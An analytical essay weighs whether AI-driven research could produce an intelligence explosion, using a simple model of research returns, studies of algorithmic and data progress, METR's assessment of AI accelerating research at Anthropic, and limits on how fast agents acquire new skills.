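An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, argued against the idea in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). The essay cites the no-free-lunch theorem and starts from the premise that every intelligence is specialized for its own circumstances. For example, Chollet doubts that a human brain in the body of an octopus would survive more than a few days at the bottom of the sea.

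Chollet adds that most of a person's intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books and tools. No individual has ever designed anything more intelligent than a person. Civilization might do so, but it has been improving itself for a long time without an intelligence explosion. Science now takes exponentially more people and money than it used to, but Chollet thinks it still progresses at a roughly steady rate because discoveries get harder and larger fields are harder to coordinate.

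In a reply the following month, Yudkowsky pointed out that the theorem averages over worlds nothing like ours, and that brains shaped by life on the savannah were good enough to get people to the Moon. Books and tools are important, but so is the brain. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have lived among books and tools and have never learned to read.

Chollet's point about individuals is much weaker than it was in 2017. An AI system no longer resembles one brain working alone, because a company can now run 10,000 agents on one problem and have them exchange results.

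The argument about science is the strongest of the four, but it leaves out that discoveries in AI can produce AI systems that do research better or more cheaply, and so lead to more research, while discoveries in physics don't give physicists faster brains. Whether this feedback outpaces the growing difficulty of making discoveries depends on how large each effect is.

### A model of returns to research

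Let r be the number of times AI efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. Efficiency here means how much useful work AI does with a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose AI does all the research, so doubling its efficiency doubles the speed of research.

To double efficiency once, researchers have to multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. The research also goes twice as fast, so we divide by two:

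time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 2 this ratio is 0.71, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.5 it is 2, and progress slows down even though AI is improving itself. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |
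| 1 | The same | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 31 years | 1,023 years |

When r is 2, the model predicts infinitely many doublings in less than three and a half years. That can't happen, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

The model also assumes that gains carry over fully to research. Suppose instead that AI improves at the tasks it trains on and only a quarter of each gain, counted in doublings, carries over. AI then has to become 16 times as efficient at those tasks (four doublings) to do research twice as fast. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort still doubles efficiency at those tasks twice, but it raises research speed by only half a doubling, or about 41%. The effective value of r for research speed is therefore 0.5, so each doubling of research speed takes twice as long as the last.

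The best argument that dependence on priors would slow progress relies on weak transfer, which can turn an explosion into a slowdown without making research any harder. At r = 2, progress accelerates only if more than half of each gain transfers.

But only ability at AI research has to carry over, and developers can train for that directly. A system that is excellent at designing and testing AI models but useless at law could still have a carry-over close to one. The ensemble hypothesis therefore doesn't rule out rapid acceleration in AI research, though it implies that the acceleration would take longer to reach law.

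Computing power for experiments is a separate limit. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which research labour and experiments matter equally, so quadrupling labour without adding computing power only doubles the rate of discovery. This halves the effective value of r, so an r of 2 becomes 1 and progress continues at a steady pace without exploding.

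Nobody knows r well enough to say which row of the table is closest. In a 2025 forecast, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organization Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers every case in the table.

### Where algorithmic progress has come from

Past progress offers some evidence about how far AI could improve without more computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Growth in computing power had contributed even more to performance than these savings.

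"Algorithmic progress" in such studies means any improvement that more computing power doesn't explain, so it combines very different things. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier estimates implied that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations one at a time from small models and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations described in the literature raised the total, but it remained under 100-fold.

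Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network, grows as models get bigger. When the researchers extrapolated this trend to the largest models, they could account for a gain of about 6,930-fold, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

This result should lower our expectations of an intelligence explosion that uses a fixed amount of computing power. AI agents could run huge numbers of small experiments because each needs little computing power, but those experiments may fail to show which designs work best at large scale. However, one design change made most of the difference, which seems to fit Yudkowsky's picture of progress better than Hanson's. Getting the full benefit of that change still took years of growth in computing power.

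Better data accounts for another part of the progress. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress* (2025) that developers have changed the transformer fairly little while greatly improving its training data. In *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), researchers filtered web text more carefully to train a model that needed 6.6 times less computation than Meta's Llama 3 8B and performed about as well on a broad set of tests. Some of that saving arose because Meta trained its model for much longer than was efficient so that it would be small and cheap to run.

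If Millidge is right, much of what looks like progress in algorithms is progress in building priors, but the improvement was still rapid. How well it carries over to research depends on which data improved. Cleaner web text may help with most subjects, while a set of programming exercises helps mainly with programming.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a detailed news summary, gives the main estimates, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly using Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability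 index.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the true speed is twice the earlier one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier speed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

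The estimates cover only well-specified tasks. Leading models do worse at work without a clear test of success, so research on well-specified tasks could be speeding up while progress at ordinary office work is not. Anthropic's models also score so highly on many of its benchmarks that those benchmarks can measure little further improvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

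Outsiders can't check the central conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, the information we would most want for estimating r and how much of each gain carries over to research.

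Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted version, argues that researchers would have to get far more than twice as much done to double overall progress. If growth in computing power and better algorithms had each supplied half of past progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, researchers would have to work nine times as fast. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times. Because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, Cotra guesses that the figure is now around ten, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally put it at 12.

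A tenfold increase is possible only if AI speeds up nearly everything that researchers do. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If that work used to take half of a researcher's time and AI can't speed it up, even instant coding will at most double the researcher's output. For a tenfold increase, no more than a tenth of the original work can still go at human speed. So either AI now helps researchers choose and interpret experiments as well as code them, or some of the assumptions behind Cotra's figure are wrong. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

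There is little evidence so far that AI can do the whole job alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers had seen "signs of life". In Owen and Bye's experiment, models working alone also fell far short of a human training method.

A doubled rate of progress is consistent with r being above or below one, because adding a large amount of AI labour would raise the rate at first in either case. After that, each doubling would take less time than the one before if r is above one, and more time if it is below one. Cotra calculates that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential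 RSI in 2027*, reads the report the same way but points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

A new method can also speed up progress without any feedback from AI to research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that three of four measures show faster progress than a steady trend since 2023 would predict. The best fit has separate trends for ordinary models and reasoning models, which started with a single jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Reasoning models probably aren't the main explanation for METR's result, because the first ones appeared during the earlier period METR used for comparison. But METR does think causes other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

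### Google DeepMind's different answer

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on a new model, reaches a different conclusion about the company's own AI research. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of that research, but also that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

Weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI much more credit. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Here the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models, though it often means an AI designing its successor alone. In *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, Faridi (2026) traces the remark to the Financial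 Times.

The two statements could both be true. If discoveries are getting harder, a lab needs more research effort to keep up its old pace, and AI could supply most of the extra effort without speeding up progress. Kavukcuoglu might also have been describing improvements that came after the safety report. But a company has reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and impressive in an interview, and an offhand remark with no figures is weaker evidence than a formal assessment.

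Anthropic and Google DeepMind may be in different positions. METR's conclusion about Anthropic rests largely on evidence it couldn't publish, so we can't tell how far the two assessments measured the same things. A company's own assessment may also be slow to recognize acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

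### How fast can an agent acquire a prior?

AI research is unusually easy for AI to speed up, because much of the work is programming and many of the results are numerical. For other fields, the argument that reliance on priors will slow progress depends on how long it takes to acquire a new prior. A person needs many years to become a surgeon or a Go master, but AI systems have several ways to learn faster.

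A new model can acquire a prior quickly by learning from data that another model generates. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a small programming model on filtered web text and on textbooks and exercises generated by GPT-3.5. Training took four days on eight chips, and the model solved about half of a standard set of programming problems on its first attempt. Training was fast partly because the model copied a prior that GPT-3.5 already had. Generated data can take a field beyond the knowledge in existing models only if something, such as a test or a proof checker, separates good examples from bad ones.

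Automated training environments can provide that check. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. At an hour a game, one person would need around 560 years of continuous play to complete that many. AlphaGo Zero's strength without search showed that it depended heavily on its prior, yet it acquired that prior in days. Developers can build similar environments for programming, mathematics and much of AI research. As models get better at programming, they can build more of these environments themselves.

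AI systems can also share what they learn. Developers can pool the experience of a thousand copies of an agent, train one model on it, and replace every copy with the result, whereas a thousand surgeons each have to practise separately. Under the ensemble hypothesis, an AI might have to learn hundreds of fields separately, but different copies could learn them at the same time. The total cost would be high, but learning all the fields might take no longer than learning the slowest one.

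More copies can't shorten the wait for feedback, however. Suppose an agent needs ten rounds of 1,000 trials to master a task, and the results of each round determine what to try next. With enough copies and equipment to run all the trials in a round at once, ten rounds of one-minute software tests take ten minutes. Ten rounds would take ten weeks if each trial required growing cells for a week, and ten years if each required running a new shop for a year. Equipment is also a limit, because a company can copy a model far more easily than a laboratory or a shop.

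Simulation can remove the wait where scientists already understand a system well enough to simulate it. Elsewhere, an agent has to get more out of each observation. Yudkowsky thinks the room for improvement is enormous. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. But Ebtekar and colleagues' 19-point example showed that a few observations can't be enough without a prior that already favours the right rule.

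AlphaFold is a more realistic guide to what existing data can do. It can predict in minutes a protein shape that might once have taken months or years of laboratory work to determine, so it has removed a slow step from much of biology. But it learned from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had determined experimentally over half a century. An AI can learn quickly from a record like that, so dependence on priors hardly slows it down, but if no such record exists, someone has to collect the data first. In medicine, collecting data on five-year outcomes can mean waiting five years, unless researchers find an earlier measurement that reliably predicts those outcomes.
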